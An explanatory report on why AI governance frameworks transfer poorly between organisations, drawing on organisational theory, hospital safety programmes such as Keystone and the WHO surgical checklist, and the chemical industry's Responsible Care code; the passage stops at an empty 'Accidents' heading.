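# Transferring AI governance frameworks between organisations: what adoption requires and why it is hard

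## What is being transferred, and what counts as adoption?

An AI governance framework is a set of written rules, roles and procedures that an organisation uses to identify, assess and limit the risks of its AI systems. A bank may have one for the software that scores loan applications, and a company that trains large language models may have one for deciding when a new model is safe to release. An organisation can copy a competitor's framework, use a published standard, or write what a law requires. In each case, people who did not devise the rules have to make them work on different systems and with a different budget.

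AI governance frameworks differ considerably in how much they fix in advance. In a *frontier safety framework*, a developer of the most capable AI models commits to testing them for catastrophic risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and to adding safeguards or stopping if the tests reveal dangerous abilities. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Most include capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Twelve companies had published such a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR.

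The *NIST AI RMF* is much more general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published this voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It sorts the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Schwartz (2024), in *Informing an Artificial Intelligence risk aware culture*, describes its purpose as changing an organisation's culture rather than supplying a checklist. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes adoption hard to see from outside, because there is no checklist to complete or certificate to earn.

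*ISO/IEC 42001*, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023, sets requirements for the system an organisation uses to manage its AI work. The organisation must have a policy, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews. An outside auditor can certify that it meets these requirements. This third-party certification covers the management system and does not establish that any particular model is safe.

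### Four stages

To say that an organisation "has adopted" a framework can mean at least four things, and researchers measure them in different ways.

| Stage | What it means | What would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness | People in the organisation know the framework exists and roughly what is in it | Answers to a survey |
| Formal adoption | The organisation publishes or signs the framework, or an auditor certifies it | A web page, a signature, a certificate |
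| Implementation | Staff carry out what is in the framework, including when it is costly | Test records, postponed releases, interviews with the people who do the work |
| Reduced risk | Harm is less likely or less severe than it would have been without the framework | A comparison with similar organisations that did not adopt it, or with the trend before adoption |

Reaching one stage of adoption doesn't guarantee reaching the next. California's Senate Bill 53 seems to reflect this. It obliges large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and most of those verbs would be redundant if writing a framework reliably led to the rest. Organisations can also skip stages. A small company may test its models carefully without having signed anything, so a count of signatories would not include it.

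Awareness is the weakest evidence of the four. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) note that the NIST AI RMF is well known, yet earlier research suggested that many who know it have not adopted it. They reason that organisations should have closed this gap more easily if they lacked only training or documentation, so they used a simulation to look for other causes. A language model, GPT-5.5, played four roles at a consumer lender, from the owner of a single system up to a top executive, and applied the RMF to two AI systems in three awkward situations. Five runs of each combination gave 120 responses, which a language model then scored against a fixed rubric.

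In all 120 runs, the simulated staff turned the RMF into activity that made sense for their role. Only 57 runs earned full marks for what Simons and Broniatowski call governance value, which means the activity improved the organisation's ability to see a problem, decide about it or correct it. Only 22 earned full marks for plausibly reducing risk, and all of those were among the 57. This overlap is partly built in, because the rubric defines risk reduction as following from governance value. A language model also produced the answers and a language model marked them, so the proportions don't estimate what happens at real lenders. Still, the simulated staff understood the framework and knew who in the company could decide what, and in most runs this was not enough to earn full marks on either measure.

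### Why a policy and the work can part company

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, offered an explanation other than dishonesty, the obvious one, for why an organisation publishes rules and its staff go on as before. Much of the later research on policies that exist only on paper builds on their explanation.

Meyer and Rowan began with formal structure, meaning an organisation's chart, departments, and written policies and programmes. The usual theory was that organisations build these things because they coordinate work efficiently. But field researchers kept finding that staff broke the rules and managers left decisions unimplemented, so efficiency could not fully explain the structure. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations also build it to gain legitimacy. A society has settled ideas, which they call "myths", about what a properly run organisation contains,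 and people accept these without checking whether they improve the work. An organisation with the expected parts gets trust, funding and some protection from blame. Their examples include safety departments and No Smoking signs, which a company needs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces the rules.

The rules that give a company legitimacy can be hard to follow. General rules fit particular jobs badly, and rules from different sources contradict one another. A company that enforced all of them strictly would slow its own work and put its inconsistencies on record. So it keeps the formal policy but does its daily work without it, which is called *decoupling*. Meyer and Rowan describe several ways this happens. Managers delegate work to professionals and do not look closely. They define goals by activity rather than result, so that a hospital's goal is to treat patients,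 not to cure them. Inspection becomes ceremonial, and accrediting agencies and boards take credentials at face value. An AI equivalent would be a review committee that reports how many systems it reviewed but not how many it changed.

The paper is theoretical, consisting of propositions and illustrations. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse, and they thought that people acting in good faith often make things work informally behind the formal structure. Other researchers have since found cases of decoupling. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a review of four decades of this research, recounts a study of Swedish Rail, where management expected a radical reform to cause something close to chaos. The reform was formally adopted, but the trains ran much as before because it had barely affected the operational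 departments.

Decoupling is not always deliberate. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes intended and sometimes unplanned. An unused AI framework is therefore poor evidence of bad faith. The difference matters because a penalty might deter a company that is faking but would do little to change one whose offices have never discussed the policy with each other.

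An organisation can also do what the policy prescribes without getting the intended result. Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), argue that this separation of means from ends has become more common and more consequential than the separation of policy from practice. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (2022), link the two. As outsiders monitor more closely, organisations move from symbolic adoption to real effort, but that effort then fails to produce the intended result. One of their cases is a research consortium that missed its goal even though its partners put in substantial resources.

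Simons and Broniatowski's simulation included two AI systems, a conventional model that scores loan risk and a language-model assistant for the staff who assess loans. Governance value appeared about equally often for both, in 27 of 60 responses for the scoring model and 30 of 60 for the assistant, but plausible risk reduction appeared in 17 responses for the scoring model and 5 for the assistant. They argue that the RMF is easy to apply to scores, thresholds and validation results, whereas the assistant's risks come from how staff rely on it, so careful governance may address the wrong risks.

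Good results after adoption can also be misleading, because harm may already have been falling and would have continued to fall without the framework. This problem is worse for catastrophic risks. People can compare outcomes only if they survived, so they will have seen few of the catastrophes that a frontier safety framework is meant to prevent, whether or not the framework worked.

### Routes and pressures

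A framework can pass from one organisation to another by three routes. First, a developer can read a competitor's published framework and write a similar one. It needs no permission and can change whatever it likes, but it gets only the text, not the competitor's tests, staff or reasons for the wording. Second, many organisations can adopt a common standard, such as the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. Because a standard has to suit all of them, each organisation must decide for itself questions such as how much risk is acceptable. Third, a law can require companies to have a framework, as Senate Bill 53 does. Under that law, each company still writes its own and can borrow a competitor's wording to do so.

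The other sociological idea that matters for transfer concerns why organisations take these routes, often with little proof that the framework works. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that once organisations form a recognisable field, rational people trying to change them make them more and more alike. This process is called isomorphism, and they attributed it to three kinds of *isomorphic pressure*. Coercive pressure comes from the state or from anyone else the organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads managers to imitate peers who seem successful. Normative pressure comes from shared ideas of proper conduct, which professionals pick up in training and carry from job to job.

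Coercion, imitation and professional norms do not map neatly onto law, copying and standards respectively. An organisation may adopt a voluntary standard because of coercive pressure. Boxenbaum and Jonsson give the example of a customer who insists on ISO certification before accepting a supplier.

Leeman, Wangen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Applying Theory to Explain the Influence of Factors External to an Organization* that coercion should be stronger the more an organisation depends on the state or on a single source of vital resources, and normative pressure stronger the higher the level of professionalisation. Imitation should grow where goals are ambiguous, people understand the technology poorly and there is little evidence about what works. They also show how a network of clinics might use all three deliberately to get its staff to follow a five-step routine for helping smokers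 quit. Insurers and accrediting bodies can make the routine a condition of funding or approval, a learning group can let clinics see that their peers use it, and a professional society can endorse it.

Their conditions for imitation describe frontier AI fairly well. If the theory is right, AI developers' frameworks would grow similar even if nobody had shown that any of them reduces risk, so the similarity is not itself evidence that they work.

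It is still unclear how accurate the theory is. Boxenbaum and Jonsson complain that after three decades researchers still had not agreed on what is supposed to become alike. One study of British public organisations found high isomorphism when it measured compliance with outside pressure, but much less when it measured convergence on a common practice. Another study found that American college programmes had grown less alike over time. However, a meta-analysis found that all three pressures make organisations more similar. The most useful result for thinking about frameworks may be an old finding that American schools were more alike at the upper levels of administration than at the levels closer to teaching, as one would expect if structure spreads more easily than practice.

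### One rule, taken apart

Suppose a company wants to adopt a rule that a model must be tested before release and held back if a dangerous ability passes a threshold. Rules like this are common: nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey include conditions for halting deployment. Copying the rule is easy, but to follow it the company must already have several things that the text does not provide.

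A capability threshold needs a test. OpenAI's framework, for instance, sets one biological threshold at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This describes a danger, but someone has to turn it into a measurement. Developers have done so by having biologists write questions and comparing the model's answers with those of experts, or by running trials of how much the model helps novices. A company that copies the threshold but has no biologists won't know where its model stands in relation to it.

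Adopting a testing rule also requires people who can run the test well. A model's measured ability depends partly on how hard the testers try to bring it out, which is why seven of the twelve frameworks include an intention to elicit full capabilities. A weak team can give a dangerous model the same low score that a harmless one would get, and the company can then release it while having followed the rule on paper.

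Someone must have the authority to stop a release. The company has to name this person before the test results arrive, and the people with a launch date to meet must not be able to overrule them. In an organisation that buys its AI, this rule needs adaptation, a deliberate change to suit the new setting. "Release" may mean switching on a tool for staff, the supplier may have done the testing, and the person with the power to refuse may be a department head who has never seen the results and has no contractual right to them.

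The company needs a record of which version it tested, when, with what result, and who decided what. Developers keep changing models after testing them, so a score for an earlier version may be weak evidence about the version customers get. Without a record, nobody can later tell whether a release was delayed because of the rule or for commercial reasons.

Last, there has to be a check by someone outside the launch team who reads the record and can have the test repeated. All twelve frameworks contain some intention of this kind, such as oversight by a board or a third party. Meyer and Rowan's theory suggests that this is also the part companies would keep ceremonial.

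Even with all of this in place, the second half of the rule requires no sacrifice until a model crosses the threshold. Before then, a company that would hold the model back can have the same record as one that would find a reason to release it, so several years of uneventful compliance are very weak evidence of what a company would do.

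## Does a safety programme that worked in one place work when it is copied elsewhere?

Nobody has yet measured harm before and after moving an AI governance framework from one organisation to another, but hospital researchers have done so with safety programmes. Hundreds of hospital units adopted the same written procedures, and infections and deaths were common enough to count. In England, researchers also spent months on the wards watching what staff did with the new procedures.

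### Keystone and Matching Michigan

A central line is a narrow tube that doctors thread through a large vein until its tip is close to the heart. They use it to give drugs and fluids, but it can also let bacteria straight into the blood. Many intensive care staff used to think the resulting infections were unavoidable when treating very sick people.

The Michigan Keystone project aimed to reduce bloodstream infections from central lines in 103 intensive care units in the mid-2000s. It asked staff to follow five practices: wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, use full sterile barriers, prefer the vein under the collarbone, and remove lines the patient no longer needed. A nurse watched each insertion using a checklist and could stop the doctor. Each unit also trained its staff in safety, recruited a hospital executive as a partner, and chose one thing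 that had gone wrong each month to learn from.

In Michigan the mean infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days in 18 months, where a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter in place for one day. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. The improvement lasted for at least another 18 months.

Keystone had no control group, so these figures alone don't show how much of the improvement was a background trend that would have happened anyway. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) describes two later studies with controls, which indicate that the programme probably did work. In one, deaths in hospital fell more in 95 Keystone hospitals than in 364 others in the surrounding region, although deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly more. In the other, a randomised trial outside Michigan, hospitals using the programme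 improved by more than the background trend.

England's National Patient Safety Agency, a government body, then ran a copy called Matching Michigan from April 2009 to March 2011. Keystone's scientific leaders advised it and supplied their tools. Data came from 215 units, 196 of them for adults. The adult infection rate fell by 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48, very nearly matching Michigan's final rate.

But the English units had joined in four groups, one after another, which made a better comparison possible. If the programme was causing the fall, units still waiting to join should have stayed near 3.7 and started improving only after they joined. Instead, each new group started at about the rate the previous group had already reached, so the waiting units had been improving just as fast as the ones taking part. The fall also didn't speed up after the training day on which staff learned the new practices.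 Infections that patients had picked up before they reached intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell in parallel. A simple before-and-after comparison, like the original one in Michigan, would have made the programme look responsible for the whole 60% fall.

The staggered start shows only that nobody could detect an effect on top of a strong trend, which is weaker than a finding of no effect. The materials were on a public website from the beginning, and the waiting units knew their turn was coming. If they started early, some of the "background" trend was due to the programme. The groups also weren't random, since organisers formed most of them by region and the last consisted of units that could not join sooner.

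### What staff did with the programme

While the programme was running, Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited 19 adult units, 17 of which were taking part. They observed for about 910 hours, interviewed 98 staff, and telephoned another 29 people who had been to the training. They judged that the programme had transformed one of the 17 participating units, boosted existing efforts in five, and changed little in the other 11.

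The researchers sorted units by how much staff credited the programme for their practice, so the split doesn't show that one unit was good and 11 were bad. A unit that already inserted its lines carefully could easily end up in the low-impact group. The researchers saw the main infection-control practices in use in every unit, including the two that had not joined. The Department of Health had made nearly the same practices official policy in 2007, and one consultant thought the only new thing was wearing a hat. The researchers also chose the units for variety, so the split can't be used to estimate the proportions across England.

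The new parts of the programme fared much worse. Only eight of the 17 units understood that staff should use the checklist during the insertion, not fill it in later as an audit, and only two consistently used it that way. Three units handed out the safety survey that was supposed to start a discussion among staff. One unit's safety team met only by email. In the 11 low-impact units, the most visible response to the programme, and sometimes the only one, was a system for collecting data. This is a mild case of decoupling, though it often happened because staff believed they were already doing what the programme required.

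The transformed unit had tried to improve before and failed. When its staff began counting infections, they found a high rate that nobody had known about. A young consultant formed a team of doctors and nurses, had senior nurses observe insertions, including those by consultants, and encouraged the nurses to interrupt if they saw a mistake. The unit's infections fell to zero. In the boosted units, local leaders used the programme's official status to ask for money and to tell reluctant colleagues that good practice was now compulsory. Dixon-Woods and colleagues concluded that agreement among a unit's senior doctors and nurses was perhaps the most important influence on how it responded.

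The researchers did not audit practice, and each visit covered only one point in time, so they may have missed later changes. One of them, Julian Bion, was also Matching Michigan's senior clinical lead, though this is less worrying because the findings were not favourable to the programme.

### Six explanations for Michigan, and what England lacked

Before the English results were available, Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Michigan*, tried to work out why Keystone succeeded. They worried that hospitals around the world would copy the checklist and miss whatever had made it work. Three social scientists questioned two of the project's leaders, who were also co-authors, and compared the leaders' experience with social theory. They proposed six mechanisms, which they called hypotheses because nobody had observed the Michigan units during the project.

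One mechanism was isomorphic pressure, the pressure on organisations in a field to become alike. Forty units signed up at first, others asked to join as word got around, and eventually the project covered 85% of the state's intensive care beds. Participation was even higher in England, but there a government agency invited hospital chief executives, and many clinicians felt they had no say. One consultant complained that the programme "was dumped on top of us from above". Staff had already been through years of national infection targets with harsh consequences for missing them, and some suspected that officials would use the new data to shame them. The suspicion remained even though the organisers promised that the data were only for learning and a respected intensive care doctor and nurse helped lead the programme.

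Keystone also built a network among its units, which joined weekly telephone calls for the first six weeks and monthly calls after that. Every six months, up to 500 people met at a residential workshop. Over time the units took over most of the agenda and told each other what had gone wrong. In England, each group got two training days, after which staff from different units did not meet again. The organisers gave up on teleconferences because so few people joined. This was the clearest difference between the two programmes. As a result, the researchers found, staff in most English units believed that whatever they did was normal.

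The Michigan leaders also had to persuade people that infections were a problem they could solve. They told the story of Josie King, an 18-month-old who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection, and showed how much infection rates varied between units. In England, many staff thought they had already solved the problem. In one unit, somebody crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". Some of them may have been right, since in any given month almost two-thirds of units reported no infections.

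Fourth, Keystone's practical measures also worked by changing how people behaved towards each other. A checklist reminds a doctor of five steps, but it also gives new authority to a nurse who holds it and may stop the procedure. Few English units used the checklist this way. One junior doctor described putting in lines with just a pair of gloves because that was how the consultant did it.

The fifth was using infection data to put pressure on units. Each Michigan unit regularly saw its own rate beside the rate for the whole group. England had a similar online tool, which worked as intended in the transformed and boosted units. In the other English units, staff sometimes dismissed a high rate as bad data, and they took a low one as proof that they didn't need to change.

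Finally, Keystone had what Dixon-Woods and colleagues call "hard edges". If a unit failed to send its data, the project's leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive and, if that did not help, asked the unit to leave. The leaders also told nurses to call them if a doctor insisted on going ahead improperly. No nurse called, but some threatened to, with great effect. English units were also pressed, but often only to submit their data. A senior nurse said staff had gone back to ticking boxes because of emails from hospital executives demanding data.

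So England lacked the network and the sense of a shared problem, and most units had only weak versions of the rest. This fits the theory well, but so do at least two other explanations. English units started with less than half of Michigan's infection rate, so they had less to improve. And Chopra and Shojania (2012), in *Recipes for checklists and bundles*, point out that chlorhexidine and a full sterile drape can by themselves cut infections about as much as the whole package. Changes in teamwork might then be a by-product, in which case the English units already had the parts of the package that reduce infections.

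The best evidence against this comes from a single unit, the transformed one. Its staff already knew what they should do, but they improved only after someone changed who could challenge whom.

### Counting the same thing

English staff had good reasons to distrust the data. Keystone's leaders had asked infection-control staff from outside the intensive care unit to report the rates, while the English organisers supplied detailed definitions but let each unit decide how to count.

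Infections were defined in two ways. An infection was "catheter-associated" if one sample was positive and a doctor judged that the catheter was the source. It was "catheter-related" if two samples, one from the catheter and one from elsewhere in the body, grew the same organism. The two-sample definition gives better proof, but *What counts?* (Dixon-Woods, 2013) explains that many English laboratories were not equipped for it, so most reports relied on a doctor's judgement. Training sessions stalled over arguments about these issues, and one nurse remembered "a lot of sniping between consultant microbiologists".

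Units also differed in how often they tested for infections. In a check of 17 units, staff took from 4.8 to 39.6 blood cultures per 100 patient-days, and a unit that takes few samples will find few infections. Some units left out patients who had had a line for only a few hours, and others left out unusually complicated cases.

Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2012), from the same project, report that the variation was mostly not due to cheating, calling it "largely artless rather than artful". Outside reviewers who reread case notes agreed with the unit's own verdict 94% of the time, so much of the inconsistency probably arose earlier, when staff decided whether to take a sample. The Health Foundation's *Lining Up* (2013) advises policymakers to be cautious about attaching rewards or penalties to such figures. In 2011, in response to Matching Michigan and its uneven reporting, specialists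 from several fields formed a collaboration to create a standardised national surveillance system. The system's first six years of results, in *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, begin only in April 2017.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has spread much more widely than Keystone. The surgical team goes through its 19 items at three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, staff confirm the patient's identity and count the sponges.

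*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) reviews 13 studies of the checklist, including the original pilot and a study of its introduction across Ontario. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes and colleagues, 2017) compares South Carolina hospitals that completed a voluntary programme with the state's other hospitals. *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland by Use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (Ramsay and colleagues, 2019) uses national records to look for a change in the trend in surgical mortality.

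| Place | What the researchers compared | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot in eight hospitals around the world | 3,733 patients before and 3,955 after, with no control hospitals | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Ontario | 109,341 patients before and 106,370 after, with no control hospitals | 0.71% to 0.65% (not statistically significant) |
| South Carolina | 14 hospitals that completed the programme and 44 others, 2010 to 2013 | 3.38% to 2.84% in the 14; 3.50% to 3.71% in the others |
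| Scotland | Trends before, during and after the checklist's introduction, with non-surgical patients for comparison | 0.76% in 2000 to 0.46% in 2014 |

The researchers counted deaths over different periods and among different mixes of operations, so the levels are not comparable between rows. Deaths still fell much more in the pilot, by nearly half, than in Ontario, where they fell by about 8%. Complications fell from 11% to 7% in the pilot but hardly changed in Ontario, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

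The popular explanation is that results depend on how much effort goes into introducing the programme. *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* (Turley, Elam and Brindle, 2023) contrasts Ontario, which introduced the checklist rapidly and with little organised support, with South Carolina, where a strong and sustained effort was associated with 22% lower mortality. This explanation is plausible and matches what happened in the English intensive care units, but these places also differed in other ways.

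The main worry about the South Carolina result is self-selection. The 14 hospitals chose to take part and finished the programme. A well-run hospital is more likely to finish a demanding programme, and its death rate might have fallen anyway. The two groups had similar trends beforehand, which helps, but the 14 hospitals may still have been about to improve for other reasons. The 22% figure also depends partly on a slight rise in deaths at the other hospitals. Among the 14, the fall was 16%.

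Ontario's low starting death rate could explain some of its disappointing result, but is unlikely to explain all of it, because Scotland's rate started at a similar level and fell considerably.

Background trends make the pilot's results harder to interpret. One of its eight sites was in Auckland, and a later study of Auckland City Hospital, included in the review by Qaiser and colleagues, found that patients' outcomes improved from 2004 to 2013, both before and after the checklist was introduced. Qaiser and colleagues also report that deaths fell in 12 of 13 studies, including the one from Ontario. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these studies compared the same hospitals before and after the checklist, and if surgery is getting safer anyway, most such comparisons will show a fall.

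The best evidence against this objection comes from Scotland. The death rate among surgical patients there fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist, 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing it, and 0.019 points a year afterwards. The rate among non-surgical patients did not improve in a similar way. However, Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider national patient safety programme, so the checklist may account for only part of the improvement.

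The Ontario study has the opposite weakness. Its researchers compared the three months before each hospital adopted the checklist with the three months after. The short window reduced the risk that a background trend would distort the results, but it also gave surgical teams little time to get good at using the checklist.

A hospital can also truthfully report that it has adopted the checklist even though its teams skip part of it. Schwendimann and colleagues (*Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, 2019) watched teams at the University Hospital Basel, which had introduced a modified version. Staff completed nearly every item at the pause before the first cut, but they carried out the checks at the end of the operation correctly in only 7 of 32 cases, mostly because the surgeon or nurses had already left or the anaesthetist was busy elsewhere.

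Effort is still the most convincing explanation for why results differ so much, but none of these four studies tested it directly. A direct test would randomly assign different amounts of help to hospitals that had similar starting rates and received the same checklist.

### Copy exactly or adapt?

Programmes transfer badly between hospitals in different countries, perhaps because their laws, budgets and habits differ, but practices also transfer poorly within a single company. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, surveyed people involved in 122 transfers of good practice within eight companies. Szulanski found that three barriers mattered more than motivation: the recipients lacked the background knowledge to use the practice, nobody fully understood why it had originally worked, and the two sides had a difficult relationship. Managers tend to blame motivation for such failures,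 for instance a department too proud to use another's idea.

These are correlations in survey answers, so they do not prove what caused the failures. But they match much of what happened in England, where even Keystone's leaders had only hypotheses about why it had worked and many clinicians distrusted the agency in charge. The English units differed in that they mostly had the technical knowledge, and motivation was a serious problem.

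The basic case for fidelity is that if nobody knows which part of a programme makes it effective, the safest course is to copy all of it. People who are free to adapt a programme might also remove its awkward parts, which may be the useful ones. One awkward part of the Michigan project was a nurse's right to stop a doctor, and some doctors telephoned the project's leaders to complain about it.

*Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* (Aveling, Martin and colleagues, 2017) offers some support for copying a programme closely. It compared Keystone, which strictly limited local changes, with a British lung cancer project in which each of 30 hospital teams wrote its own improvement plan. The lung cancer project had a randomised control group, and both groups improved about equally on most measures in the national audit. However, the share of patients getting active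 treatment rose by 5.2% in the project's hospitals and 1.2% in the others. Keystone and the lung cancer project differed in too many other ways for the comparison to settle whether close copying works better. Supporters of close copying should also consider Aveling and colleagues' point that leaders can insist on strict rules more easily when the evidence behind those rules is strong.

Abimbola, Patel and colleagues (2019), in *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare*, argue that programmes succeed because people on the spot keep adjusting the official plan to what is feasible and affordable. Staff also care more about rules they helped to write. Turley and colleagues interviewed 51 surgeons, nurses, anaesthetists and administrators in five rich countries, and those who had modified the surgical checklist often described a stronger sense of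 ownership. For example, they had added checks for blood clots or moved the question about blood loss to a moment when the surgeon was listening. However, people willing to spend an hour discussing a checklist may be more engaged with it than most staff, and the interviewees were describing their engagement rather than patients' outcomes.

In Madagascar, a charity and the health ministry made adapting the checklist part of the training. *Evaluation of a countrywide implementation* (White, Baxter and colleagues, 2018) describes a three-day course for 427 staff at 21 hospitals, where each team spent part of the first day rewriting the checklist for its own operating room. The trainers also donated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, because no hospital had enough of them to do one of the checks. Three to four months later, 65% of the staff who answered a questionnaire reported always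 using the checklist in full. This is encouraging, but it is self-reported, and at least one trainer joined each follow-up visit.

Keystone's leaders fixed the principles and let each unit design its own checklist. Dixon-Woods and colleagues conclude that fidelity should cover how a programme works as well as its parts. England kept most of the parts but lost the regular contact between units, which mattered more. This is a sensible way to settle the argument over whether to copy a programme exactly or adapt it, but it requires knowing how the original worked, and usually nobody does. A cautious organisation might change the format freely but be slow to drop any step that gives someone the power to object.

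### What is different about AI

Matching Michigan's organisers were copying a programme with a measured benefit. Michigan's infection rate had fallen by about four-fifths, and few people doubted that clean hands and antiseptic prevent infections. A company that copies a competitor's frontier safety framework usually has no comparable evidence that the framework works. If the copy then achieves nothing, the company can't tell whether it copied the framework badly or the original never worked.

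The harms that frontier safety frameworks address are also far rarer than catheter infections. English intensive care units recorded 884 infections acquired in the units over about 439,000 catheter-days, which was enough to reveal a trend. But a typical unit recorded none in most months and could have learned very little from its own figures. Everyone hopes that the number of AI catastrophes will be zero both before and after a company adopts a framework. If it is, comparing the two periods cannot show whether the framework helped.

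Many AI harms, such as wrongly refused loans or leaks of customer data, are common enough to count, so companies could study them by repeating the English design. A group could agree on definitions and adopt the NIST AI RMF one after another, preferably in random order, with those still waiting serving as the comparison. The companies would have to look equally hard for problems, because a company that searches its records less thoroughly will report fewer failures, just as a unit that took fewer blood samples reported fewer infections.

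Background trends would be harder to account for than they were in hospitals. Central lines changed little during Matching Michigan, whereas a company may replace its AI model several times in two years. English infections were already falling, so a simple before-and-after comparison risked giving the programme too much credit. If a company is using AI for more of its work, harmful incidents may instead increase even though its framework is preventing some of them, and the same comparison would then make a useful framework look like a failure.

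## Do voluntary codes and certificates change what organisations do?

To find out whether a voluntary code works, researchers need to measure the same harm at organisations that signed it and at those that did not. They can do this for the American chemical industry because, since 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency has required all but the smaller chemical plants to report the toxic substances they release each year, regardless of whether their owners have signed a code.

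### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster also hurt other chemical companies, because most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, created a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The code contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices, on subjects from emergency planning to waste.

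The code required certain activities but let each company set its own targets. Members had to achieve "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the code, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

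Many economists would expect a code like this to fail. Suppose a member spends $10 million on cleaner equipment. It pays the whole cost, but every chemical company benefits from the industry's better reputation. That reputation will recover without the company's $10 million if the other members clean up, and the money won't be enough to rescue it if they don't. The company therefore does better by free riding, which here means signing the code and spending little, and every other member can reason the same way.

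Membership can also weaken a company's existing reasons to improve. When every company follows the same code, outsiders find it harder to pick out the bad ones, and after an accident a member can cite the code as evidence that it was not negligent.

The code could still have worked. A company as large as Du Pont bears so much of the damage to the industry's reputation that it may gain from acting alone. Members also met often, so the better companies could embarrass the worse ones and share methods that saved money. DiMaggio and Powell described such influences as isomorphic pressures, and King and Lenox asked whether they were strong enough to overcome free riding.

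King and Lenox used reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, 130 of which were members in 1990. They added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size, in that branch of the industry, in that year.

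Members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but this comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They were more confident that the code had not made members improve faster.

Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a typical member could have truthfully advertised a large reduction since signing. Most of that reduction was a background trend, like the fall in English infections during Matching Michigan. However, after 1990 the rate of improvement rose among non-members but not among members, and King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing the two groups understates the code's effect.

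### Which companies joined

King and Lenox found that members were larger than other chemical companies and depended more on chemicals. They were also better known, as measured by whether business students recognised their names. Members worked in dirtier branches of the industry, and their plants polluted more than similar plants in the same branch.

Companies chose whether to join, which creates the same selection problem as with the South Carolina hospitals that volunteered for the surgical checklist programme. Here the bias could go either way. A simple comparison makes the code look less effective than it was if companies joined because they found pollution hard to reduce, and more effective if they joined because they were already planning to clean up.

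In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias by looking for factors that push a company to join but do not directly affect the plant being studied. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining now costs Dow less, since it already has to do some of the required work. But Dow joins as a company, so its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, although nothing has changed there. If plants that became members for reasons like this go on to pollute less, the code probably caused the reduction.

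The method assumes that Dow does not apply what it learned in New Jersey to Louisiana. That assumption is questionable, since companies do copy improvements from one plant to another. If Dow did so in this example, the code would look better than it was, because Dow would get cleaner in Louisiana for a reason unrelated to membership.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and first found that members' plants released about 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than otherwise similar plants. After they accounted for which companies chose to join, the gap shrank to between 3% and 5% and was not statistically significant, so most of it came from the kind of company that joined. The corrected results also showed no benefit from the code. The most favourable figure within the margin of error was a 2% reduction, and they could attribute a significant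 reduction to the code at only about 1% of members' plants.

That was a working paper. The 2013 published version used 3,278 plants and reached a harsher conclusion, that membership *raised* a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. Such a big change between versions is a reason to distrust any exact figure. It is safer to say that three analyses of early Responsible Care looked for an average reduction in pollution and none found one.

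### Accidents

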